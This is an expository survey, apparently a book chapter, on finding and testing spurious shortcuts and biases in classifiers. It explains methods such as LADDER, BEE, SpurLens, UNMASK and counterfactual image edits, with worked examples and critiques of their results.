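
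### Unfair reasons that look plausible

The poor district in the loan example causes the opposite problem. People in poor districts may well default more often, and many texts describe this social pattern, so the checker accepts the district as a reason. Yet the district may stand in for race or for past discrimination in lending, and the loan model then judges a reliable applicant who lives there by the neighbours' record.

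COMPAS is a much-discussed dataset of American defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. Black defendants were more likely to be classified as high-risk. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) points out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods might explain part of this pattern. More police make more arrests even where the number of crimes is the same, so arrest records partly measure policing. The claim that people with more arrests are more likely to be arrested again is plausible and probably true, but using it as a reason to keep someone in prison may repeat the unfairness that produced the data.

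Stradiotti and colleagues dealt with this by making a rule. Besides using a language model, they scored explanations against fixed lists of relevant and irrelevant features:

α = (number of listed features treated correctly) / (number of listed features)

An explanation treats a relevant feature correctly by giving it some weight, and an irrelevant one by giving it none. It counts as plausible if α, the share of listed features it treats correctly, is above 0.5. For COMPAS, the list held only race and sex, both marked irrelevant. With two features, α can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so an explanation passes only if it gives no weight to either. The researchers chose this list to prevent discriminatory reasoning, which doesn't imply that race and sex have no statistical link with arrests.

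Stradiotti and colleagues instead asked the language model whether the scores were reasonable given the features' "known importance", and their prompt didn't mention fairness. The two standards led to different verdicts. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict which explanations would count as low quality, and on COMPAS it reached an AUC of 0.99 with the fixed rule but 0.70 with the language model's judgements. The rest of the procedure was the same, so the difference comes from the labels, partly because a rigid rule is easier to learn. They don't report how often the language model objected to race.

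An auditor can avoid some of this confusion by asking two separate questions: whether the feature predicts the outcome and through what chain of causes, and whether it is acceptable for this decision to depend on it. A language model can help with the second by pointing out relevant laws or earlier disputes, but the answer depends on rules and values that the people responsible have to defend. For the district, the checker might output "yes" for the first question and "possibly unlawful" for the second, so the auditor would notice the feature.

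### What to do with the verdict

These cases are reasons not to use a checker as the final judge. The usual reply is that people can treat its verdict as a reason to investigate further. The checker would then follow an objection such as "hydroxychloroquine was not shown to help" with a suggestion of what to look at next, perhaps how long each patient survived after admission. Unlike the checker, the person who follows this up has access to the records. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend a similar division of work, in which language models screen large numbers of explanations and people study the ones that need attention.

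Whether to withhold a prediction because its explanation is poor depends on whom the system serves. Stradiotti and colleagues built a system that withholds such predictions and passes the cases to a person. In their main experiments, it withheld a prediction if the explanation was unfaithful, unstable or implausible. This protects a patient or defendant from a decision that nobody can justify. But it would be a bad filter for an auditor, because it also holds back the faithful but implausible explanations that expose a model's faults.

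The reply also works only if someone reviews the explanations the checker accepts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations reveal a bad reason, and the checker flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. A person then reviews 135 explanations and finds 40 bad reasons, which makes the review worthwhile. Ten bad reasons remain among the 865 explanations that passed, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain about one. Choosing the sample deliberately would be more efficient, starting with explanations that cite features that could stand in for race, sex or wealth, since the checker is most likely to accept those for the wrong reason.

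## How do foundation models find biases that nobody listed in advance?

Auditors who test a list of suspected biases will miss any bias that isn't on the list, however good their tests are. In the ox audit, people had to notice the palm tree in the pictures before they could list it. Manual searches like this often find nothing. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier search of ImageNet in which people marked the spurious features of an interpretable network. They found none for nearly two-thirds of the classes.

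A longer list doesn't always help either. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) pasted a yellow box and a red box onto every picture in a bird dataset. The yellow box was to the left of the red one in 95% of the training pictures of one class, while the positions were random in the other class. The classifier learned to use the arrangement as a shortcut. A program that lists the objects in a picture would miss this shortcut because it would report the same two boxes for both classes.

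A search for unlisted biases can start from a model's errors, weights or explanations. In each case, a foundation model helps put the findings into words so that people can read and test them.

### Starting from the errors

An error slice is a describable subset of the data on which a model fails much more often than on the rest. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of all collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but 50% of those in patients without a chest tube, a drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients without a tube are an error slice, and the classifier may be relying on the tube. That would be dangerous, because these patients include those nobody has treated yet.

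Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) looks for such slices without needing labels for attributes like the tube. It embeds every picture with a model such as CLIP and groups pictures with similar embeddings, labels and predictions. It then takes the groups where the classifier does badly and describes each one with the phrases closest to it. FACTS (2023) first trains the classifier to rely more heavily on simple rules, such as "water means waterbird". Pictures that break the rule then stand out more, but FACTS examines this specially trained model instead of the one in use.

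B2T (2024) extracts keywords from captions and uses CLIP to score how strongly each keyword matches the misclassified pictures. For example, "bamboo" scores high for waterbirds because many of the misclassified waterbirds have bamboo behind them. HiBug asks a language model to suggest biases that might explain the errors, but gives it no text from the data.

Ghosh and colleagues, whose method LADDER competes with these four, argue that Domino and FACTS often group pictures that have little in common. They also consider keywords and generic suggestions too shallow for fields such as radiology. LADDER gives a language model sentences that reflect the classifier's errors and prompts it to infer what might be wrong.

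### How LADDER works

LADDER first translates the classifier's embeddings into the space of a vision-language model, using a linear map like the ones described earlier. For one class at a time, it averages the translated embeddings of the pictures that the classifier got right and subtracts the average of those it got wrong:

Δ = mean of π(Φ(x)) over correct pictures − mean of π(Φ(x)) over misclassified pictures

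Here Φ(x) is the classifier's embedding of picture x, and π is the map. For example, suppose the space had only two dimensions, "collapsed lung" and "chest tube", and the averages were (0.8, 0.7) for the correctly classified pictures and (0.7, 0.1) for the misclassified ones. The difference is (0.1, 0.6). All the pictures show a collapsed lung, so the first values mostly cancel, and most of the difference is in the chest tube dimension.

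LADDER then searches a collection of sentences and keeps those whose embeddings have the highest dot product with Δ, 200 for everyday photographs and 100 for medical images. The sentences don't have to describe the same pictures. For example, the X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), while the sentences came from radiologists' reports in another collection. Several of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes.

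Next, a language model reads the sentences with a short description of the task. It sees no pictures, and the prompt leaves out the name of the dataset and giveaway words such as "water" or "tube". The model returns a list of attributes that the classifier may rely on, with five test sentences for each. LADDER scores every picture in the class against each attribute:

s(x) = π(Φ(x)) · t

t is the average embedding of the five test sentences. Pictures that score below a cut-off count as lacking the attribute. These pictures form an error slice if the classifier's error rate on them is at least 10% above its error rate for the whole class.

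For the bird images with boxes, the first attribute on LADDER's list was the relative position of the red and yellow boxes. The language model could propose this spatial relation because the captions described where the boxes were. The list also included two attributes that nobody had planted, small birds and birds on branches.

### What LADDER found

Ghosh and colleagues used six datasets with known shortcuts. They also retrained the last layer of each classifier on data balanced for the attributes that LADDER had named. The table shows accuracy on the worst-affected group before and after retraining.

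| Dataset | Task | Known shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 69.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 62.2% | 88.9% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | not given | not given |
| NIH chest X-rays | Collapsed lung | Chest tube | 60.3% | 76.2% |
| RSNA-Mammo | Breast cancer | Calcifications | 69.8% | 76.4% |
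| VinDr-Mammo | Abnormal mammogram | Calcifications | 45.6% | 82.5% |

The researchers scored the slices themselves with Precision@10. For each known slice, they took the proposed slice that fitted it best and calculated what fraction of its ten most confident pictures belonged to the known slice. The final score is the average of these fractions over all known slices. LADDER beat Domino and FACTS throughout, by 50% on the medical images. Because only the best match counts, a method that proposes more slices has more chances to score well, and false proposals don't lower its score.

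When LADDER sorted the chest X-rays by whether the patient had a chest tube, the classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with a tube and 31% in patients without one. The true gap is probably smaller, because accuracy for patients without a tube was 60.3% when the researchers identified them from separate annotations, as in the table. LADDER sorts X-rays by the classifier's embeddings and derives the attributes from a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, so X-rays with a low score will tend to be errors even if some of them do show a tube.

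Calcifications, small deposits of calcium in the breast, are an odd shortcut for the mammogram classifier to be using, because radiologists treat some kinds as a sign of cancer. The slice still matters because the classifier overlooks other signs, and so misses more cancers that have no calcifications. The search was also less open for mammograms, because the sentences came from templates covering about ten features, such as masses, density and skin thickening, and the language model could propose little else.

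Some biases involve information that captions don't contain. Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model patient records and DICOM headers instead of sentences, all from correctly classified cancer cases. DICOM is the standard file format for medical images, and its header stores technical details. The model's proposals included the patient's age and the photometric interpretation, which records whether low pixel values mean white or black. Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10% between the two photometric interpretations. These tests used the recorded values, so they avoid the circularity in the chest-tube result.

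The age gap may have a medical cause, since older women usually have less dense breast tissue, which makes tumours easier to see. The pixel format is very unlikely to have one, though it may indicate which machine or hospital produced the image. Each record has only about a dozen fields, so a program could have tested them all without a language model.

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the search with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Each language model proposed a somewhat different set of attributes, but all four named ocean and boat for waterbirds, bamboo forest and tree branch for landbirds, and chest tube for collapsed lungs. This overlap is unsurprising because the retrieved sentences already mentioned boats and tubes, and published research had discussed these shortcuts. The choice of language model barely affected the repairs on Waterbirds and CelebA,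 but GPT-4o and Gemini did better on medical images.

The source of the sentences can matter too. For everyday photographs, descriptions written by LLaVA, a vision-language model, worked about as well as captions. For X-rays, radiologists' reports gave better results than descriptions from two medical models.

### Searching without labels

All these methods need labelled pictures, because otherwise nobody knows which predictions are errors. Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, start from only a description of the task. A language model proposes ways in which pictures of a class might vary, such as the shape of a birdhouse, and writes a caption for each variant. A retrieval model then fetches matching pictures from a large unlabelled collection, and the caption serves as their label. The bias score of a variant b is:

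score(b) = accuracy on b − average accuracy on the other variants

If the classifier recognises 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 70% of cylindrical ones and 60% of spherical ones, the score for rectangular is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, where 0.65 is the average for the other two shapes. The method found biases that the annotations of its two test datasets did not cover, and it outperformed B2T, which had access to labels. However, retrieval errors can look like classifier errors. If a search for spherical birdhouses returns lanterns, the classifier will seem biased against spherical birdhouses.

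### Starting from the weights

A classifier's errors reveal a shortcut only if the test data include images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class. If none of the peafowl images includes a firefighter, for example, errors on that class can't show that the classifier has linked firefighters with fire trucks. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) use a method called BEE to look for such links in the classifier's weights instead.

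BEE trains a single linear layer on top of a foundation model such as CLIP. Each class k has a list of weights, w_k, as long as CLIP's embeddings, and the classifier scores a picture by the dot product of the two. At the start, w_k is simply CLIP's embedding of the class name. Training then moves it towards anything that helps to recognise the class in the training pictures, including things that only happen to accompany it. The weights stay in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so BEE can compare them with phrases:

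score(k, c) = w_k · e(c) − min over all classes k′ of w_k′ · e(c)

Here e(c) is the embedding of phrase c. Suppose "firefighter" has a dot product of 0.30 with the weights for "fire truck", and its lowest dot product for any class is 0.05. Its score is the difference, 0.25. If "outdoors" has a dot product of 0.20 for "fire truck" and its lowest is 0.17, its score is only 0.03, because it suits nearly every class.

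BEE sorts the phrases by score and plots the scores as a curve. It cuts the list where the curve falls furthest below a straight line between the curve's two ends, so the number of phrases kept varies between classes.

BEE takes the phrases from captions of the training pictures, or directly from the data if the task is about text. Before scoring them, it has to remove those that properly belong to a class, the step that requires world knowledge. For the smaller datasets, a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) does most of this. For ImageNet, BEE used only WordNet, a hand-compiled database of word relations, which left 368,170 phrases. The WordNet filter removes broader and narrower terms, such as "vehicle" for a fire truck. "Ladder" is neither, so BEE could list it as spurious even though a ladder is part of the truck.

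### What BEE found

Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the proposed links on ImageNet by generating 1,000 pictures for each prompt and checking them by hand. Some pictures showed an animal alone, and others showed it with the suspected object.

| Animal | Added to the picture | Recognised alone | Recognised with addition | Predicted class that BEE expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
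| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The peafowl result is hard to explain away, because the classifier chose the class that BEE had named and no picture contained a fire truck. The Bernese mountain dog result is weaker evidence. Over half the answers were neither the dog nor the lobster, and ImageNet has a class for carbonara, so some of those answers may have been fair descriptions of the pasta.

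Networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP also failed on these pictures, to very different degrees. With firefighters present, an older version of ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl, a newer version recognised 80.1%, and a very large network from the RegNet family recognised 99.6%. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the link comes mainly from the dataset, not from CLIP. These differences suggest that a network's size and training also affect how much it uses the link.

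The results for text are more modest. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, BEE linked "troll", "hate" and "hypocrisy" with offensive comments, though these words seem at least partly relevant to the task. The researchers then classified comments by comparing them with short prompts. Adding BEE's phrases to the prompts raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 33.1% to 53.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 80.2% to 71.0%.

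In a medical test of BEE, researchers trained a classifier to decide whether notes from chest examinations reported any disease. BEE linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" with the label "no finding", probably because healthy patients' notes often say that an examination showed nothing, while other notes describe the disease without mentioning the examination. When the researchers added "chest examination" to every note, the classifier recognised a smaller share of the notes that reported disease, a fall of 2.2%. They also wrote a sentence stating that both examinations had found disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". That mistake would be serious in a hospital, but the researchers invented the sentence, it is only one example, and the average effect is small.

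In a further experiment, Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from the training data, such as waterbirds on land. They then trained classifiers with a penalty that kept the weights of all classes equally close to the phrases BEE had named. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 43.2% to 57.9% on Waterbirds and from 18.6% to 31.3% on CivilComments. Randomly chosen phrases raised it to only 46.6% and 19.1%, so most of the gain came from naming the right phrases. On CelebA, accuracy stayed near 10% regardless of which phrases were used.

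BEE can't find a shortcut that captions leave out or that CLIP's embeddings don't preserve, and the pixel format of a mammogram could easily be such a shortcut. BEE also analyzes the weights of a layer trained on top of a foundation model, so the phrases it finds are only possible biases for any other classifier trained on the same data.

### Starting from the explanations

Researchers can also start with the parts of the input that drove the model's decisions and look for what they have in common. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does this for classifiers that sort recordings into applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, the researchers chose a second sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. They trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with its companion, and another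 on clips without the companion.

One method explains an audio classifier's decision by masking 0.1-second segments of the recording and giving each an importance score, much as LIME does for parts of an image. It silences everything except the most important 10% of the recording, and six audio-language models describe what is left. A language model then extracts five concepts from each model's captions of 30 clips per class. The method keeps a concept only if it recurs within its class, is absent from the other classes, and has support from at least three of the six audio-language models.

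The researchers didn't assume that every classifier had learned its planted shortcut. They tested each one with and without the companion sound, and counted a shortcut as learned if recall fell significantly without it. (Recall here is the average of two shares, the target clips and the other clips that the classifier gets right.)

| Target sound and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concept that pointed to the companion |
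|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" (5 of 6 models) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The method clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, in the bird classifier, it gave only "continuous sound", which a person could still follow up by listening to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, so it served as a control, and none of its concepts mentioned a clock. None of the companion sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained without them.

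The control matters because every applause clip of the first kind contained laughter, so captions of randomly chosen segments might have mentioned it whether or not the classifier used it. Every dog clip likewise contained the clock, and its absence from the concepts suggests that the explanation step does filter out unused sounds. But this is one pair, and a clock may be easier to miss than laughter. Captioning random segments of the same clips would show how much the explanations contribute.

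Some captions wrongly described applause as an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched cry as sneezing, and both errors got enough votes to be kept. "Beep" also appeared among the concepts for applause, perhaps because the silencing had cut music off abruptly and the result sounded like a beep. "Crowd noise" was probably correct, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels, and it may point to a shortcut that nobody had planted.

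Bolaños and colleagues introduced the three-of-six rule to remove concepts that a single model made up, but it can also remove correct concepts that only one model found. Audio Flamingo Next alone produced all ten expected concepts, including wind. The other five models missed wind, so the vote discarded it. Qwen3-Omni produced only six of the ten. The researchers defend the vote by arguing that nobody knows in advance which concepts each model will miss. An auditor could keep a separate list of the concepts that only one model names and listen to those clips as well.

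### Models that answer questions or make pictures

Language models that accept images also rely on shortcuts. SpurLens looks for objects that affect whether such a model reports seeing something else. For each target, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranks pictures by how clearly each of these appears. SpurLens then asks the model being tested whether it sees the target. SpurLens measures how much recognition drops when the accompanying object is missing, and how much more often the model reports an absent target when that object is present.

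On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of targets when the strongest accompanying object was present and 67.6% when it was not. When the target was absent, the model still reported it in 11.2% of pictures with that object and 1.4% of those without. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a smaller gap in recognition, with 96.9% when the object was present and 86.4% when it was not, and its false reports were 6.8% and 0.3%. Warning three of the tested models about the misleading object made little difference.

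Because SpurLens keeps only the largest gap for each target, chance inflates the figures somewhat. Hosseini and colleagues report, however, that the gaps are larger than those from random rankings.

An image generator's pictures can't be checked against a correct answer, so *OpenBias* (2024) measures how varied they are. A language model reads captions and proposes possible biases, such as in the gender of doctors. The generator makes pictures from the captions, and a model that answers questions about images records the doctor's gender in each. *OpenBias* rates a bias as more severe the further the answers are from an even split. An even split isn't always the right standard, because a generator that put snow in almost every picture of a polar bear would also count as biased.

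Later papers describe biases that OpenBias misses. *MineTheGap* (2025) tested it on the caption "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket". OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the basket's material as possible biases, then discarded both because the caption already specifies them. In *AutoDebias* (2025), OpenBias detected biases with 31.1% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the paper's own method, partly because OpenBias was not designed for details such as spiky hair. Both papers present rival methods and use test material chosen for their own studies.

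### What each method needs

The choice between these methods often depends on the data and model access an auditor has. An auditor may have no labelled data for a downloaded classifier, or may see only the answers of a commercial model.

| Method | Starting point | Labels | Text from outside the method | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Errors | Class of each picture | Phrases to describe slices | Predictions |
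| FACTS | Errors | Class of each picture | None to find slices | Must train it specially |
| B2T | Errors | Class of each picture | Captions | Predictions |
| HiBug | Errors | Class of each picture | None | Predictions |
| LADDER | Errors | Class of each picture | Captions, reports or records | Internal embeddings |
| Classifier-to-Bias | Task description | None | Task description | Predictions |
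| BEE | Weights | Class of each training example | Captions or the texts themselves | Weights of the last layer |
| Audio study | Explanations | Class of each clip | None | Outputs for masked clips |
| SpurLens | Proposed objects | Whether the target is present | None | Answers |
| OpenBias | Captions | None | Captions | Generated pictures |

Where the table lists captions, a captioning model can usually write them, but anything it leaves out is then lost to the search.

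All of these methods can run without a planted bias, but researchers need one, or an already documented shortcut, to measure how much a method misses. On an ordinary model, they can check the biases a search proposes but can't count the ones it missed. Hosseini and colleagues accept this limit and aim to find strong cues reliably, not to find all of them.

Measuring false alarms requires models without the suspected shortcut, which the audio study included. Such measurement is especially important for LADDER, because its prompt has the language model complete the statement that the classifier "is making mistake as it is biased toward" some attribute. The prompt doesn't let the language model answer that nothing is wrong, so it will propose biases even for a classifier that has none, and only the test on the data can rule them out.

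## How is a suspected bias shown to drive the model's decisions?

A feature can correlate with both the labels and a model's predictions without the model using it. Auditors who call the feature a shortcut are claiming that the model uses it, so they need evidence beyond these correlations.

MNLI, for example, is a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Suppose "never" appears in 100 of 1,000 contradictions and in 37 of 1,000 other pairs. The odds of finding the word are 100 to 900 in contradictions and 37 to 963 elsewhere, which gives an odds ratio of:

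(100 / 900) / (37 / 963) ≈ 2.9

The word is linked to contradictions, probably because people who have to contradict a sentence often just add a negative. But the calculation uses only the data, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on them relies on the word.

A trained model will probably answer "contradiction" more often when a pair contains "never", but so would a model that understood every sentence perfectly, because more of those pairs are contradictions. Looking only at pairs that are not contradictions is more informative. If the model wrongly answers "contradiction" for 12% of those with "never" and 5% of those without, its errors vary with the word. Something else about these sentences, such as their length, could still be responsible. LADDER's chest-tube result has the same weakness, since patients with a tube may differ from other patients in ways that also show on an X-ray.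 *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) makes this objection to SpurLens, which compares pictures that happen to contain an object with pictures that don't.

To show that the model uses "never", someone has to intervene by removing the word while keeping the meaning of the pair, then check whether the prediction changes.

### How UNMASK tests a text classifier

UNMASK uses two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o reads training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether two sentences share more than two words. Running this code on the same example always gives the same answer. Language models are less consistent. When Qwen3-32B looked for the patterns by reading, it agreed with the code 93.9% of the time overall but only 84.8% for patterns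 that combined several conditions.

Qwen also checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code.

UNMASK next tests each of the 172 patterns for a statistical link to each of the three labels. That makes 516 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 26 would pass by luck even if no link were real. UNMASK therefore corrects for the number of tests, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats the test on a separate part of the data. From the patterns that pass both times, it keeps the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision. It then checks whether the model wrongly predicts the linked label more often when the pattern is present.

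For each pattern that remains, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove it without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen then labels the new text without being told the original label, and UNMASK accepts the edit only if the two labels match. If they don't, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again. The final measurement is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the linked label:

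Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If the classifier gave a pair an 80% chance of being a contradiction before the edit and 68% after it, Δp is −12 points. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the average drop in probability is more than 3 points and is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

### What UNMASK found

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that people often train further as classifiers, because earlier research had established which shortcuts each learns from MNLI.

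| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Used | Used |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Used | Used |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
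| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Used | Used |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Used | Not confirmed |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Used | Not confirmed |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Used | Not confirmed |
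| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Both models learned from the same data, so statistics about the data could not have revealed this difference.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true, but this case is only weak evidence for it. The pattern is rare, which left only 27 edited pairs, and the researchers estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. The average fall of 7.4 points was larger than the falls for two of the patterns that UNMASK confirmed.

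On CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns on both models. Six of the patterns contained words for religion, race or sexual orientation. Together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset, although UNMASK did not use those annotations. It missed the other two, men and women.

The researchers then used the confirmed patterns to repair the models. They trained a small model that sees only the patterns and combined its output with the classifier's, so the classifier gains little from learning the patterns itself. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs on which counting shared words often gives the wrong answer. With a simpler version of the repair, UNMASK's patterns brought BERT to 63.8%, while single words chosen by basic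 statistics brought it to 60.5% in one run, so a simpler method of finding patterns could achieve much of the gain.

On CivilComments, the best repair was to retrain the last layer on data balanced for the patterns. This raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the patterns could replace those labels. The causal test contributed little to this result. Using only the nine patterns that passed a stricter test on BERT, instead of all ten, added 1.17 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

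### Why the sentiment result matters

UNMASK had now confirmed 19 of 20 patterns on BERT, which could mean that almost any rewriting lowers the model's confidence. As a control, BERT classified film reviews from two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, as positive or negative. The statistics again selected ten patterns per dataset, such as "terrible" for negative reviews, with average odds ratios of 4.94 and 5.14. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test with edits, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average change in confidence was below one point on both datasets.

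An auditor who relied on the statistics would have reported twenty shortcuts and perhaps tried to fix them. On IMDB, retraining the last layer to fix them changed accuracy from 92.07% to 91.85%. This control is small because it used only one training run of BERT.

The test shows only that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words, such as "terrible", when the meaning stays the same. The edit has to keep the review negative, so it replaces "terrible" with other negative wording, which BERT also recognises. This doesn't show that BERT ignores the original words, so the paper's appendix goes too far when it describes them as correlations that models "have learned to ignore".

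The largest change on CivilComments, 66.8 points on BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative, so it is odd to call them spurious. The edits were meant to keep each comment's label, but with only two labels, a toxic comment can become much milder and still count as toxic. BERT's lower score might then be a reasonable response to milder text. UNMASK can measure how much a model depends on a word, but someone still has to judge whether the model should depend on it.

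The same judgement is missing from a further experiment on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. When a prompt concerned personal information, answers containing a refusal phrase were more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing to reveal personal information may be the better answer. The experiment also tested no model, so its result describes only the data.

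### When language models write and approve the edits

Ravuru and Srivastava used models from different companies to write and approve the edits, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. Qwen, which approved the edits, still matched the majority's label only 80.3% of the time on a set of sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that Qwen had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label (49 of 50 comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs). The five failures among the sentence pairs were borderline, such as when "never" had become "rarely".

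A few bad edits can distort the average when the effects are small. Suppose one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a model with no shortcut correctly lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 80 points each time. The average would fall by 8 points, about as much as the 7.9 points for negation words in the table. The actual errors were milder, but they shifted the result in the same direction.

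For three of the contradiction patterns, RoBERTa provides a good check on whether the edits badly damaged the meaning. Both models received the same edits, and RoBERTa's average change was under 3 points. If the damage had been bad, RoBERTa's results should have changed substantially too. The check doesn't help with negation words, because both models' results changed in that case.

Edits can also leave too much of the pattern in place. In the paper's worked example, the second sentence denies that temples in Nepal may have the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrites this to say they "cannot" have it because the style "is unknown". The code accepts the edit because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words, even though GPT-4o's instructions forbid replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym. If BERT responds to negation in general, it will also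 respond to "cannot", and the test will underestimate how much BERT uses the pattern.

GPT-4o also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, as it did here with four. The change in probability may then come from any of them, and the researchers describe it as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. Rewriting the same sentences but keeping the pattern would show how much the rewriting alone changes the prediction.

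UNMASK can't find shortcuts such as a bias towards a topic or a writing style, because nobody can express them as a simple line of code.

### Editing pictures

Code cannot confirm that an edit to a picture removed one feature and changed nothing else. The ox audit avoided this problem by generating new pictures without an ox, but it then had no original to compare each one with.

A counterfactual edit changes a real picture just enough to change a classifier's decision. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduces a method called DiME for making such edits. A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise in small steps, and DiME steers these steps to raise the classifier's score for a different class. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic, and the differences between the original and the edited picture show what the classifier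 responds to. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, DiME did better than earlier methods on five of six measures.

UNMASK needs a named pattern before it can edit anything, whereas this method makes the edit first and someone then has to interpret it. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise blond hair partly by gender, because few men in its training data are blond. If the method edits a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier calls it "not blond", the result may be a blond man, and anyone comparing the two pictures can see that the hair hasn't changed.

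*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method that uses this comparison to correct the classifier. For each training picture, the method generates an edit that changes the classifier's answer. A teacher then decides whether the edit changed the relevant feature, such as the hair. If it didn't, the edited picture joins the training data with the original label, so a picture edited to show a blond man is still labeled "blond". The classifier then trains again, and the cycle repeats.

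Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, also use the teacher's answers to decide when to stop:

feedback accuracy = edits that the teacher accepts / all edits

If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 edits, the feedback accuracy is 15%, and the classifier usually changes its answer for the wrong reason. Ordinary validation accuracy would not reveal this if the validation pictures contained the same shortcut.

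They tested the method on five datasets. In one, they pasted copyright tags onto faces so that the tags correlated with smiling. Another contained tissue samples from several hospitals, where a model can mistake the look of a hospital's scanner for a sign of cancer. The method did better than the alternatives they tried, especially when data were scarce and the shortcut was strong. Bender and colleagues point out that edits can also reveal what a heat map can't, such as a model's sensitivity to an object's size or to something missing from the picture.

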